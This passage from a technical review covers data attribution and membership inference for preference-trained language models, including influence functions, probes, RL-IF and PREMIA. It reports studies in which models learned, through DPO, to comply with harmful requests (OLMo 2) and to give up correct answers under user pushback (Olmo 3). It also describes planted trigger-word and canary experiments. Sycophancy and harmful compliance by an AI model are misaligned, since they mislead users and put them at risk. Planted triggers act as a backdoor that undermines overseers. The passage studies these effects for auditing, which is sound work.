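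Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, tested deletion by retraining. They used a model with 1 billion weights and about 8,500 comparisons between short summaries, and estimated the effect of the inverse Hessian with the iterative conjugate gradient method. Removing the most harmful 10% of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by at most 1.5%, which is not statistically significant with 1,000 test comparisons. To save computing, they also discarded the posts being summarized, so the reward model could not learn whether a summary was accurate.

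Their test against gradient similarity is more informative. Gradient similarity did about as well as random choice at finding harmful comparisons, but better than the influence function at finding helpful ones. Removing the 30% of comparisons it ranked as most helpful reduced the reward model's accuracy to about chance. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias suggest that curvature matters mainly for comparisons that contradict a consensus in the data. If so, dropping the Hessian saves computation but makes it harder to find the cases an auditor is usually looking for.

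### Attribution for DPO

The same derivation works for DPO with the DPO loss in place of the reward model's. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, leave out the Hessian and obtain this score for a comparison:

$$s = \beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big\langle\, \bar v,\; g_w - g_l \,\big\rangle$$

Here $m$ is the comparison's current margin, $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, and the angle brackets are a dot product. The vector $\bar v$ is the average of $\beta\,\sigma(-m)(g_w - g_l)$ over the validation set. In the dementia example, the coefficient in front was 0.043. That comparison scores highly if making response B more probable and response A less probable moves the weights in a direction that improves the model's fit to the validation set. A high score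 means the comparison is helpful; Min and colleagues use the opposite sign.

Comparisons with middling scores proved to be better training data than those with the highest scores. Zhang and colleagues ranked 5,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback by score, split them into thirds, and continued training two small models on each third. The lowest third made the models worse at ranking unseen pairs. The highest third helped at first and then led to overfitting, while the middle third gave steady improvement. The researchers attribute this to the validation set, which is an imperfect sample of what people want.

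They also found that a comparison can help one model and harm another. In the company's case, scores computed for DPO run 41 would not apply to a later model trained on the same file. Recomputing the scores is slow without compression, since 5,000 comparisons took about ten hours on one GPU for a model with 1 billion weights.

For RLHF, Li and colleagues trace the reward model's scores, rather than the policy's behaviour, to particular comparisons, and they leave out the rollouts. Their check on the results was also weak, because they mainly picked out examples that looked harmful and found that the scores mostly matched that judgement.

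### A behaviour with a concentrated cause

A stronger test starts from a behaviour that nobody planted and ends with retraining the model. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri describe such a behaviour in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The model refused certain harmful requests after supervised fine-tuning, but after DPO it complied with them if they came with a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit.

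Their method uses activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, instead of gradients:

1. Collect 150 prompts on which the model refuses before DPO and complies after it.
2. Run both responses to each prompt through the earlier checkpoint and average the activations over each response. Subtract the refusal's average from the other, then average over the prompts. The result is a direction, called a probe.
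3. For each training comparison, subtract the rejected response's average activations from the preferred one's.
4. Rank the comparisons by how closely this difference points in the probe's direction.

The comparisons at the top of the list had a preferred response that complied with an explicit or insulting request and a rejected one that refused. Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 comparisons and repeating DPO cut the harmful behaviour by 63%, without lowering scores on tests of mathematics, instruction-following or excessive refusal. Swapping their labels instead cut it by 78% but slightly lowered mathematics scores. With small deletions, however, a gradient method and a language model judge both did better than the probe.

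The largest reduction, 84%, came from removing every comparison with responses from the four worst of the 20 models that wrote the data. This required a record of which model wrote each response, but not individual scores.

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) explains why a probe can approximate an influence function. The paper uses influence functions to measure how training examples affect the strength of a chosen direction in the activations. If the Hessian is replaced with the identity matrix and the way the weights connect one text to another is ignored, the influence formula reduces to a dot product between that direction and the change a training example makes to the activations. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the simplest probe and 1,161 seconds with influence functions, excluding the time to prepare the inverse Hessian.

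The shortcut works best when the training examples resemble the behaviour they cause. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned models on mixtures of ordinary and harmful examples, using SFT data rather than comparisons. Probes did well at finding the harmful examples when these were bad medical advice that made a model malicious, but the simplest probe sometimes failed to find them at all when they were mistaken solutions to mathematics problems.

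### A behaviour spread across the dataset

The same probe method failed on a later model from the same developer. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 gave up a correct answer when the user objected. They used 1,000 factual questions and 11 objections, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." The rate rose from 12% before DPO to 32% after.

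They could not find comparisons that rewarded this. Only 4% of the data had more than one turn of conversation, and a text search of the whole dataset found 11 examples where a user corrected a fact. None of them showed the model wrongly giving in. The data did not reward agreement in general either. When only one of the two responses endorsed a user's false premise, that response was preferred just 10.6% of the time.

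The cause was the choice of models that wrote the responses. Nearly half of the data came from delta learning, in which a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every preferred response and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected response. The large model deferred to users 22.5 times as often as the small one. DPO trained Olmo 3 to resemble the large model and differ from the small one, so Olmo 3 learned the large model's sycophancy along with its quality. Training on this part of the data alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, and reversing all its labels produced 0.6%. Across 15 models trained on other pairings, the difference in sycophancy rate between the two models that wrote the responses explained about three-quarters of the variation in the trained models' rates.

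| | Harmful compliance, OLMo 2 | Giving way to users, Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour visible in the comparisons | Yes | No |
| Comparisons removed by probe score | 30,000 of 378,000 | Up to 60,000 of 260,000 |
| Effect on the behaviour | 63% lower | Little or none |
| What changed it most | Dropping four source models | Reversing which model's responses won |

Blank and colleagues tried another selection method, which looks for comparisons that push a model towards a described behaviour. Under the settings used for Olmo 3, training on the 25,000 comparisons it ranked highest made a model no more sycophantic than training on 25,000 chosen at random. As few as 75,000 comparisons were enough to produce the full effect on sycophancy, so a developer could discard over 70% of the dataset without making the model less sycophantic.

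The two studies are consistent. Attribution ranks comparisons, which helps only if some matter much more than others. In OLMo 2's data, some pairs rewarded compliance and others rewarded refusal, so a ranking could separate them. In Olmo 3's data, each pair from the two Qwen models carried a little of the same difference, so it remained in the data whichever pairs the developer removed.

Label errors are usually a concentrated cause, since they stand out against correct labels on similar comparisons. If thousands of annotators mildly prefer responses that are longer or agree with the user, the cause is probably more diffuse and closer to the Olmo 3 case, though Blank and colleagues tested only model-written responses and one kind of sycophancy. For a diffuse cause, the useful fields in the lineage record are those shared by many comparisons, such as the response models, the vendor and the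 instructions. A developer can change these without knowing which comparisons matter.

### What retraining would have to show

An influence score predicts how a model would behave if it were trained without a particular comparison, but that model has not been trained. To test the prediction, the company would return to the model as it was before preference training, remove the flagged comparisons and train again with the same settings. If the prediction is right, the unwanted behaviour should be less common on prompts that were not used in the scoring. With RLHF, the test means retraining both the reward model and the policy.

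A fall alone proves little, because removing any large group of comparisons can change a model. The company also needs to remove an equal number at random. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) reports that in reinforcement learning, ranking training steps by gradient size alone, with no target behaviour, did about as well as proper attribution. A method that only picks out comparisons with large gradients would beat random removal without tracing the behaviour, so the company should also remove a group chosen by gradient size.

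The company must repeat each run with several random seeds. Suppose it flags 5,000 of its 300,000 comparisons as the source of flattery. Three models trained on all the comparisons flatter users in 30%, 31% and 33% of test conversations, and three trained without a random 5,000 do so in 29%, 32% and 32%. If removing the flagged comparisons lowers the rates to 18%, 20% and 21% and leaves other abilities intact, those comparisons were a cause as a group, though some of them may have contributed nothing. If the rates are instead 28%, 30% and 32%, either the company flagged the wrong comparisons or the cause is spread across many of them. Removing larger groups, or reversing labels by source, would help to tell which.

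Such a test would probably detect no effect from the annotator's 200 comparisons. If they express common preferences, their effect is likely to be smaller than the difference between two training runs with different random seeds, so a null result would not show that the effect was zero. The company could estimate the effect by adding up the comparisons' influence scores, but it could not confirm the estimate by retraining.

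## Tracing influence through reinforcement learning

The company can estimate how the annotator's 200 comparisons affected DPO run 41 by adding up their influence scores, because deleting the comparisons would leave the rest of the dataset unchanged. This does not work for runs 44 and 45, because the policy trained on rollouts it had generated itself, and removing one item changes the rollouts it generates afterwards.

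Suppose that early in a training run, the reward model gave a high score to a rollout that opened with a compliment. The update made compliments slightly more common in the next round of rollouts, and the reward model scored those highly too. If the company deleted the early rollout from its logs and recalculated the updates from the remaining texts, it would still be training on later compliments that exist only because of the early one. An influence function for fixed datasets has the same problem, since it assumes that removing one record leaves the others unchanged.

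### Two links to join

To trace flattery in run 45 back to the annotator, an auditor has to connect the comparisons to the reward model and the rollouts to the policy. The influence scores of Min and colleagues cover the first link, and several newer methods cover the second. No published method appears to trace a single comparison through both links. Hu and colleagues, who study rollouts, set aside the selection of preference data as a separate problem. Liu and colleagues tested their method RL-IF, which appeared in October 2026, on a language model, but they took the reward from a ready-made hate-speech classifier, so their test involved no comparisons.

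The links are hard to join because they concern different changes. Methods for rollouts estimate what would happen if training had skipped a rollout. Deleting a comparison instead changes the scores of all the rollouts. In principle the chain rule covers this:

$$\frac{df}{d\varepsilon} = \sum_{j} \frac{\partial f}{\partial r_j}\;\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x_j,y_j)^{\top}\,\frac{d\phi}{d\varepsilon}$$

As before, $\varepsilon$ is a small extra weight on the comparison, and $d\phi/d\varepsilon$ is the resulting shift in the reward model's weights. The gradient in the middle converts that shift into a change in the score of rollout $j$. The factor $\partial f/\partial r_j$ is how much the policy's final behaviour $f$ depends on that score, including the score's effect on later rollouts. Perhaps someone could adapt RL-IF to estimate this factor, but nobody seems to have tried.

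For example, suppose deleting the comparison lowers the scores of four rollouts for the same prompt by 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.06. GRPO compares each score with the group's average, which falls by 0.03. Relative to that average, three of the scores rise by 0.01 and the fourth falls by 0.03. The company would have to trace the effects of such changes for every rollout in the run, and even the small language-model run in the RL-IF experiments produced 19,200 rollouts.

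*Multi-Stage Influence Function* (Chen, Si and colleagues, 2020) set a precedent for following influence through several training stages by tracing a fine-tuned model's predictions back to its pretraining data. But fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, while a policy gets only scores from the reward model.

In *Behavioral Canaries*, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) measured both links for a whole group of records. They put a rare marker into some documents and gave positive feedback to responses about those documents when the responses contained a distinctive pattern, such as a short run of emojis. The planted records made up 1% of the data. On one dataset, the marker raised the reward model's score for the pattern by 0.48 points, but raised the pattern's log-probability in the trained policies by only about 0.08. On another dataset, the figures were 0.53 and 0.12.

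Chen and colleagues conclude that about 17–23% of the signal passes through reinforcement learning. This percentage is rough because it divides a log-probability by a reward score, and the effect was strong in some policies and undetectable in others. The signal collapsed when planted records made up less than 0.1% of the data. The annotator's 200 comparisons make up 0.07% of the 300,000 total and, unlike the planted records, were not designed to be detectable.

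### Attribution within one round

Hu and colleagues avoid the circular dependency by analyzing one round of training at a time. They study proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm related to GRPO that limits how much the policy can change in each round. The policy generates a batch of rollouts, and PPO updates the policy on that batch several times before it generates more, so the batch is a fixed dataset within the round.

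To score a record $z_i$ from the batch, they adapt TracIn, a method that follows the updates as they happened instead of assuming that training reached a minimum:

$$I_i = \sum_{j:\,z_i\in\mathcal{B}_j} \big\langle \nabla f(\theta_j),\; \nabla \mathcal{L}^{\mathrm{PPO}}(\theta_j, z_i)\big\rangle$$

The sum runs over the updates $j$ whose minibatch $\mathcal{B}_j$ contained the record. $\mathcal{L}^{\mathrm{PPO}}$ is the objective PPO maximizes, and $f$ is the target. A positive score means the record pushed the policy towards a higher value of the target. An auditor could use the log-probability of a flattering reply or an estimate of the total reward as the target.

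The scores helped explain why some records hurt learning. In FrozenLake, a simple game in which an agent crosses a grid, the most harmful records tended to have badly wrong advantages (estimates of how much better an action was than expected). Poor moves had high positive advantages, and good moves had negative ones. In RLHF, the advantage depends partly on the reward model's score, so a rollout flagged as harmful might be an unremarkable text that the reward model overrated. In that case, the auditor should next look at the comparisons used to train the reward model.

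The score does not include the way an update in one round can lead the policy to collect better data in later rounds, a limit that *BXRL* (2026) also points out. Hu and colleagues concede that their scores lack a clear counterfactual meaning, so the company cannot tell from a score of 3 what the finished model would have been like without the rollout.

Influence is still hard to trace when answers are checked automatically. If the company used the annotator's prompt about dementia in RLVR, it might want to know the influence of the prompt alone. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) measures this with a dot product between the gradients for a training prompt and a test prompt. An accurate estimate normally requires the current policy to generate new rollouts for every prompt, so the paper aims for an approximation that needs less compute.

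### Following a record across rounds

Liu and colleagues show what a single round can miss with LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing. Some records that steadied the lander looked harmful in the short term but improved the policy over several rounds. RL-IF is their attempt to measure the longer effect. They define a record's influence by an imaginary rerun, in which training skips one use of the record $z^*$ and then carries on, with the policy writing new rollouts as it goes:

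$$\text{RL-LOO}(z^*; f) = f(\tilde\theta_T) - f(\theta_T)$$

LOO stands for "leave one out", $\theta_T$ is the final weights of the real run, and $\tilde\theta_T$ is the final weights of the rerun. RL-IF estimates this difference without the rerun. It starts from the step that training would have skipped, $\frac{\eta}{b}\nabla\ell(z^*)$, where $\eta$ is the step size, $b$ the minibatch size and $\ell$ the training loss. It then follows the resulting shift in the weights, $\Delta$, through every later update:

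$$\Delta_{\text{after}} = A\,\Delta_{\text{before}} + B\,\Delta_{\text{start}}$$

The subscripts stand for the moments after and before the update and for the start of the round. The matrix $A = I - \eta H$ is the optimization effect. It is the same multiplier that shrinks, grows or spreads a comparison's effect when the dataset is fixed, with $H$ again the batch's average curvature. The matrix $B$ is the sampling effect, which exists only because the policy writes its own data:

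$$B = -\frac{\eta}{b}\sum_{x}\nabla\ell(x)\,\nabla\log P(x)^{\top}$$

Multiplying $\nabla\log P(x)$ by $\Delta_{\text{start}}$, the shift at the start of the round, gives the change in the log-probability of record $x$. Multiplying that change by $\nabla\ell(x)$ gives the change in the record's contribution to the weight update. The formula uses the shift at the start of the round because the policy generates all of the round's rollouts before the first update. $B$ is zero in the round that contained $z^*$ because the policy had generated that round's rollouts before training on $z^*$. The influence estimate is the dot product of the final shift with the gradient of $f$.

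Suppose a hypothetical model has one weight, $A$ is 0.8, $B$ is 0.05, and the shift is 1 at the start of a new round. The shift is 0.8 + 0.05 = 0.85 after one update and 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.05 = 0.73 after two. Without the sampling effect, it would be 0.64 after two updates.

RL-IF can score every record in a stretch of training by working backwards through the updates once, but it needs the weights at each update. The language-model experiment made 32 updates per round and traced influence two rounds ahead. If a developer did the same while training all the weights of an 8-billion-weight model, the 64 saved copies of the weights would take up about a terabyte.

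### How well the scores predict reruns

Since random variation between runs usually hides the effect of a single record, Liu and colleagues used the linear data modelling score, which tests predictions about groups. They drew 100 random groups of 4,096 records from two rounds of training. For each group, they retrained 32 times without it, letting the policy generate new data, and averaged the change in validation loss. They then added up the influence scores within each group and compared the groups' ranking by this total with their ranking by how much their removal changed the loss. A score of 1 means the rankings match exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

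| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | FrozenLake, single records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.031 | −0.063 | not reported |
| TracIn | 0.055 | 0.138 | 0.538 |
| RL-IF, optimization effect only | 0.191 | 0.218 | 0.461 |
| RL-IF, both effects | 0.192 | 0.218 | 0.687 |

The numbers in the FrozenLake column are not comparable with the others because they come from a different test, an ordinary correlation with the measured effects of removing single records.

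RL-IF did better than TracIn on both group tests, but a score of 0.2 is low. Squaring it suggests the estimates account for about 4% of the variation in the ranking. Some of the shortfall may come from noise in the retrained models, which would lower even a perfect method's score.

Ant and HalfCheetah are control tasks in which a simulated robot learns to move, and each record is one time step of movement. Liu and colleagues did not report a comparable score for their language model, so it is unknown whether RL-IF's estimates are equally accurate for text rollouts.

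The sampling effect made almost no difference for the two robots. It appeared to matter in FrozenLake, where the loss had much lower curvature and the step size was larger, though the 0.461 estimate has a large standard error (0.161). Liu and colleagues do not establish when the sampling effect becomes dominant. An auditor who drops it to save computation is therefore assuming that what held for two robots also holds for RLHF, which nobody has checked. The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent, not Adam.

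### A planted behaviour with a known cause

*BehaviorTrace*, released by Nautiyal in October 2026, tests attribution on a language model whose unwanted behaviour has a known source. The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, learned to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT". Ten supervised examples introduced the association. GRPO then ran for 1,000 steps, and during the first 200 a random half of the rollouts could earn a bonus of 8 points for containing "QZXBT". The attribution methods had to find the rollouts that received the bonus.

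Nautiyal confirmed in an earlier, closely matched setup that such rollouts caused the behaviour. Retraining without them lowered its frequency by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points on three seeds, while removing the same number of other rollouts at random had no effect.

| | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final test prompts answered with "QZXBT" | 100% | 40% | 70% |
| Boosted rollouts found by the best targeted method | 40.4% | 39.2% | 42.1% |
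| Boosted rollouts found by gradient size alone | 42.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
| Boosted rollouts found by chance | 9.4% | 9.4% | 8.6% |
| AUC for single rollouts, gradient direction | 0.486 | 0.624 | 0.629 |
| AUC for single rollouts, gradient size | 0.726 | 0.524 | 0.737 |
| Alignment at the trigger word | 0.230 | 0.114 | 0.295 |

The targeted methods found over four times the number of boosted rollouts expected by chance. But ranking by gradient size alone, which uses no information about the behaviour, found 4.2 to 4.5 times that number and matched or beat the best targeted method on two of the three seeds.

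The way GRPO calculates advantages explains this. If four rollouts for a prompt all receive a reward of 0, none is better than average and the group contributes nothing to the update. If one receives the bonus of 8, the average is 2 and the standard deviation is 4, so the boosted rollout gets an advantage of +1.5 and the others get −0.5. The bonus itself therefore created large gradients. The methods had found the steps where the model was learning something, but among those steps they did no better than chance, partly because all the rollouts in a step shared one gradient, so no method could tell them apart.

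Nautiyal then computed a separate gradient for each rollout, but fluency, the probability the model assigns to a response, confounded the results. At the checkpoint he analysed, 82–93% of responses already contained "QZXBT", so a response without it had a low probability. Fluency alone identified the behaviour at least as well as every gradient method he compared with it on the same responses. On seed 2, for instance, fluency had an AUC of 0.724, against 0.669 for gradient direction.

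The AUCs in the table are adjusted for fluency. Gradient direction worked on seeds 1 and 2, and gradient size worked on seeds 0 and 2, but these results were unstable. When the same seed 1 checkpoint generated a fresh set of responses, the AUC for direction fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which is indistinguishable from guessing.

Nautiyal got one result that held on all three seeds by comparing the gradient at the word "QZXBT" itself with a target built from places where the word had occurred in real responses. The last row of the table gives the cosine between the two, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. When he instead built the target by placing the word at the start of a reply, the cosine was close to zero on two seeds and −0.111 on the third. The signal probably disappears from whole-response gradients because the word is a small part of a long text.

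This is a small study by one independent researcher, with one model, one algorithm and three seeds. A text search would have found "QZXBT" without any gradients. Flattery or gentle advice is spread across a response, and it is not known whether word-level attribution would work for them. The negative results are more worrying for an auditor, because the methods struggled even though the behaviour had a concentrated, deliberate cause.

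### Checks an auditor can apply

If an auditor reports that 2,000 particular rollouts caused the policy in run 45 to flatter users, the problems in *BehaviorTrace* suggest four checks before the company acts on the report.

| Check | What the auditor does | What would count against the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Target-free control | Ranks rollouts by gradient size, ignoring flattery | It picks out much the same rollouts |
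| Fluency baseline | Ranks rollouts by how probable the policy finds them | It identifies flattering rollouts just as well |
| Repeated seeds and draws | Repeats the analysis on new responses and new training runs | The result appears in some and not in others |
| Retraining | Trains again without the 2,000, and again without 2,000 chosen at random | Flattery falls by similar amounts, or not at all |

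Retraining is the strongest check, but it is easy to do wrongly in reinforcement learning. The policy has to generate new rollouts after the point of removal, because replaying the old ones would ignore how the removed data changed what the policy sampled. With GRPO, the auditor also has to decide what removing a rollout means. In the group with rewards of 8, 0, 0 and 0, removing the boosted rollout leaves three equal rewards, so the other three rollouts also stop affecting the update.

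The auditor should also confirm that the stored gradients include the relevant weights. An early version of *BehaviorTrace* kept only the first 65,536 entries of each gradient. These covered about 43 rows of the table that represents the model's vocabulary, and the trigger word was not among them, so every result from that version was meaningless. The training logs held hashes of the rollouts instead of the text, so Nautiyal had to analyse newly generated responses. A company that expects to audit a run has to keep the text of the rollouts, although it may contain personal details from the prompts.

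### Why better training does not prove the attribution

Most work on attribution in reinforcement learning uses attribution scores to improve training. I-PPO, which Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026) introduce in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, discards rollouts whose gradients point away from the gradient of a validation set of good solutions. It improved results statistically significantly in 36 of 45 settings, mostly in mathematics, physics and everyday reasoning. RINSE, the filter that Liu and colleagues built on RL-IF, runs a few rounds of training, removes the records with the worst scores and repeats the updates without them. It matched standard training on six control tasks with 42.8% fewer rollouts on average, and it reduced a language model's toxicity more than three times as fast.

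These gains are useful, but a filter can help without identifying causes correctly. On Ant, RINSE more than doubled the best average reward, from 734 to 1,643, even though its scores correlated at only 0.19 with the measured effects of removing data. Removing more of the records scored as harmful did not always help either. On HalfCheetah, discarding half or all of them left the policy worse than it was without filtering.

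Shu and colleagues found that random filtering performed worse than I-PPO, so the benefit does not come just from training on less data. It could still come from something that correlates with the scores, such as gradient size. I-PPO also uses good solutions from its validation set during reinforcement learning, which ordinary PPO does not.

A filter also only needs to be right on average. Removing 1,000 rollouts improves training if 600 were harmful and the other 400 were helpful to the same degree. But an auditor who blamed all 1,000 for the harm would be wrong about 400 of them.

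## Testing whether a comparison was used when the records are closed

Every method described so far needs the company's data, logs or checkpoints. An annotator whose request goes unanswered has none of these, and a user or a regulator may not either. They have the model, or at least its outputs, and perhaps their own copy of the comparisons. Membership inference means judging from these alone whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Records in the training data are called members, and all others are called non-members.

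A test gives each record a score and flags those above a threshold. Researchers usually report the test's AUC, which is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member.

### What the tester needs

Tests differ mainly in the access they require. Token probabilities are the probabilities a model gives to each successive word, or piece of a word, in a text.

| Access | What the tester can do | Who might have it |
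|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Sample many responses to a prompt and measure how alike they are | Anyone with an account |
| Token probabilities | Check whether the model finds a text unusually probable | Anyone who can download the model |
| Token probabilities from the policy and the reference model | Measure how far training moved each response | Anyone, if the developer released both; otherwise perhaps a regulator |
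| Weights | Train a copy of the model further and see how it changes | Anyone who can download the model |

The tester also needs the record, so an annotator who remembers the question about a father with dementia but kept neither response cannot test the comparison. Even a correct positive result would show only that the comparison was used, not that it came from that annotator, since someone else may have made the same choice about the same pair.

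### A score for the whole comparison

A model may find a text probable because it trained on that text, or only because the text is ordinary English. PREMIA, which Feng and colleagues designed for preference data, separates the two by dividing each response's probability under the policy by its probability under the reference model. The score for a comparison is the preferred response's ratio minus the rejected one's:

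$$s = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

In the dementia example, the log-ratios partway through DPO were +2 for response B and −1 for response A. The ratios were therefore 7.39 and 0.37, and the score was 7.02. Before training, both ratios were 1 and the score was 0.

A score of 7 does not show that the company used this comparison, because a policy that had learned to give gentle advice from other people's comparisons would also favour B. The test works only if training raises the scores of members more than those of similar non-members.

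The preferred response tends to dominate the score because the formula subtracts ratios rather than their logarithms. If A's log-ratio fell from −1 to −5, the margin in the DPO loss would more than double, but the score would rise only from 7.02 to 7.38.

Feng and colleagues tried the test on questions from Stack Exchange, where the answer with more votes counts as preferred. The members came from the dataset's training split and the non-members from its evaluation split. These are the AUCs for Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion weights:

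| Training | Preferred response alone | Rejected response alone | Whole comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| RLHF with PPO | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

On a second dataset, IMDB film reviews in which the more positive text wins, the AUC for whole comparisons after DPO was only 0.56. The task was too easy to leave much trace, as Mistral-7B was already ranking over 90% of the pairs correctly a fifth of the way through its first pass over the data. Once a simple rule covers every pair, the policy behaves the same way on members and non-members. GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, reached an AUC of 0.77 on the same data, perhaps because it relied more on individual examples.

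This suggests that the annotator will find it hard to detect a comparison that expresses a common preference, but may be able to detect an unusual one. Deleting the unusual comparisons is also most likely to matter.

The test can work with a reference model other than the one the developer used. When Feng and colleagues tested a 7-billion-weight OpenLLaMA model against the 3-billion-weight version, the AUC on Stack Exchange was 0.88, compared with 0.91 for the proper reference. An outsider could therefore test a model whose developer never released the earlier checkpoint, if a closely related model is public.

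### Why RLHF hides comparisons better

The contrast between DPO and PPO held for all seven models that Feng and colleagues tested on whole comparisons from Stack Exchange. AUCs were 0.90 to 0.93 after DPO and at most 0.54 after PPO.

The likely reason is that PREMIA measures the probabilities of the two responses the annotator compared, and DPO trains directly on those responses. A PPO policy trains only on its own rollouts and may never generate anything close to either response.

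PPO did learn from its training, so a failure to learn does not explain why its data was harder to detect. Its responses earned a higher average reward than DPO's (−0.77 against −1.04), although this measure favors PPO, which optimizes that reward directly. The experiment tested only the policy. The reward model was trained on the comparisons themselves, so publishing it may expose more of the data than publishing the policy would.

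Feng and colleagues also give a proof that DPO exposes at least as much about its members as PPO does. The argument is that DPO can fit the two responses in the data directly, while PPO has to do well on average over everything the policy might write. It rests on several assumptions:

- There is no KL penalty, so $\beta$ is zero.
- Both methods reach the best possible solution of their objectives.
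- One constant threshold separates suspicious losses from ordinary ones, whatever the record.

Setting $\beta$ to zero in the DPO loss would stop training, so the proof uses a rewritten objective that keeps the reward and drops only the penalty. The real DPO runs used a $\beta$ of 0.4. A second result does not need the constant threshold, but assumes instead that the losses on different records are independent and identically distributed. The main text and the appendix give different error terms for PPO in one of the supporting bounds. The proof establishes only "at least as much", which allows for no difference, so the evidence for a large gap comes from the experiments, not the proof.

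### A benchmark with matched data

*OLMo-Detect*, published in October 2026, reports much less encouraging results. It tests 18 methods on OLMo 2, whose training data is public, and matches members and non-members with unusual care. If the members are older or more technical than the non-members, a test can separate them by date or style without detecting membership.

For the DPO subset, the researchers built the non-members as follows:

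1. Take WildChat prompts that Ai2 had not used for OLMo 2.
2. Run Ai2's procedure on them to generate responses and labels.
3. Discard any record if 20% or more of its 13-grams appear in OLMo 2's training data.
4. Choose members from the real DPO data whose overall word frequencies and length match those of the remaining non-members.

They then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart from the words alone, without using OLMo 2. It scored 0.49, so the words were almost no help in identifying which group a text came from.

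On this subset, the average AUC was 0.50 for 16 of the tests, and for the eight that did best across the whole benchmark. Across all types of training data, the best result was 0.68. Zlib, one of the two tests that reached it, is among the oldest and simplest. It compares the probability the model assigns to a text with how much an ordinary compression program can shrink it.

The DPO subset has only 110 to 113 members for each model size. With about 100 records in each group, chance alone can move a single AUC by 0.08 in either direction. A single test could therefore miss a weak signal, but not one as strong as PREMIA's.

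### Why the two results differ

The figures 0.93 and 0.50 come from different tests on different models.

| | Feng and colleagues | *OLMo-Detect* |
|---|---|---|
| Model before DPO | Available to the test | Not used by any test |
| What the test scores | The difference between two responses | A single text |
| Comparisons in training | Up to 80,000 | About 367,000 to 378,000 |
| Passes over the data | Three | One |
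| Training after DPO | None | RLVR |
| Members and non-members | Two splits of one dataset | Matched by vocabulary and length |

The differences in the first two rows probably explain most of the gap. Feng and colleagues also ran five of the tests that *OLMo-Detect* uses, including Zlib. These tests reached AUCs of only 0.54 to 0.60 on the preferred responses from Stack Exchange, after the same DPO training of Mistral-7B. Using the reference model raised the AUC to 0.80, and using both responses raised it to 0.93. Without those two advantages, the two studies' scores are fairly close.

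The remaining difference could come from training. Three passes give a model more chance than one to fit individual records, and Feng and colleagues' theory predicts that a larger dataset exposes each record less. RLVR may also have weakened some of the traces DPO left in OLMo 2. Nobody seems to have varied these factors one at a time.

The members and non-members could differ in subject or style, which might have inflated PREMIA's result. This seems somewhat less likely because the same two sets produced an AUC of only 0.52 on the PPO models, and a difference between the texts alone would probably have raised that AUC too.

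Running PREMIA on OLMo 2's DPO subset would settle much of this. The experiment is feasible because Ai2 has released the pre-DPO checkpoints, but *OLMo-Detect* does not include it. Until someone runs it, 0.93 is best read as the score a well-equipped tester can achieve when a model has trained repeatedly on a modest dataset, and 0.50 as the score standard tests achieve when a model has made one pass over a large one.

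### Tests for RLVR prompts

A company might also have used the annotator's prompts in RLVR. The tester would then be checking for the use of a prompt alone, with no fixed response whose probability they could measure.

Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed the difficulty in *From Representation to Readout* by mixing 64 mathematics problems into RLVR training and holding back another 64. Two tests based on the probability of the reference solution scored 0.49 to 0.50 after RLVR, but 0.66 to 0.92 after supervised training on the same problems. The RLVR reward depended only on the final answer, so training never pushed the model towards the wording of the solution. RLHF policies are hard to test for a similar reason.

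Membership did affect behaviour slightly. Accuracy rose from 14.1% to 17.0% on the members and fell from 13.2% to 8.8% on the non-members. Newer tests check for changes like these.

The most demanding one is DIBA, from Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*. It works in three steps:

1. Sample several responses to the prompt from the model and from its checkpoint before RLVR.
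2. Measure how often each model answers correctly, and how far the token probabilities have shifted between them.
3. Feed these measurements to a classifier that has learned from prompts whose membership is known.

DIBA reached AUCs of 0.71 to 0.84, with members and non-members drawn from the same set of problems. It did best on prompts where training had changed the model's success rate, and was close to chance on prompts the model always answered correctly both before and after training. Its false alarms were mostly easy prompts that the model had improved on without training on them. A tester needs the earlier checkpoint, token probabilities, a program that checks answers, and labelled examples. Few annotators have these.

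Min-kNN Distance is a test that needs only a model's outputs. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, found that RLVR makes a model's answers to the same problem more alike, particularly for problems it trained on. The test samples 32 answers to a problem, counts the edits between each answer and the one most like it, and averages the ten smallest counts. A low average suggests that the model trained on the problem. The average AUC over eight models was 0.70, and rewording the prompts barely changed the result for the one model Zhang and colleagues checked.

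The test also detected prompts that a developer had used for distillation, with an AUC of 0.76. So a positive result may mean that the developer trained the model on another model's answers to the prompt rather than using the prompt in RLVR.

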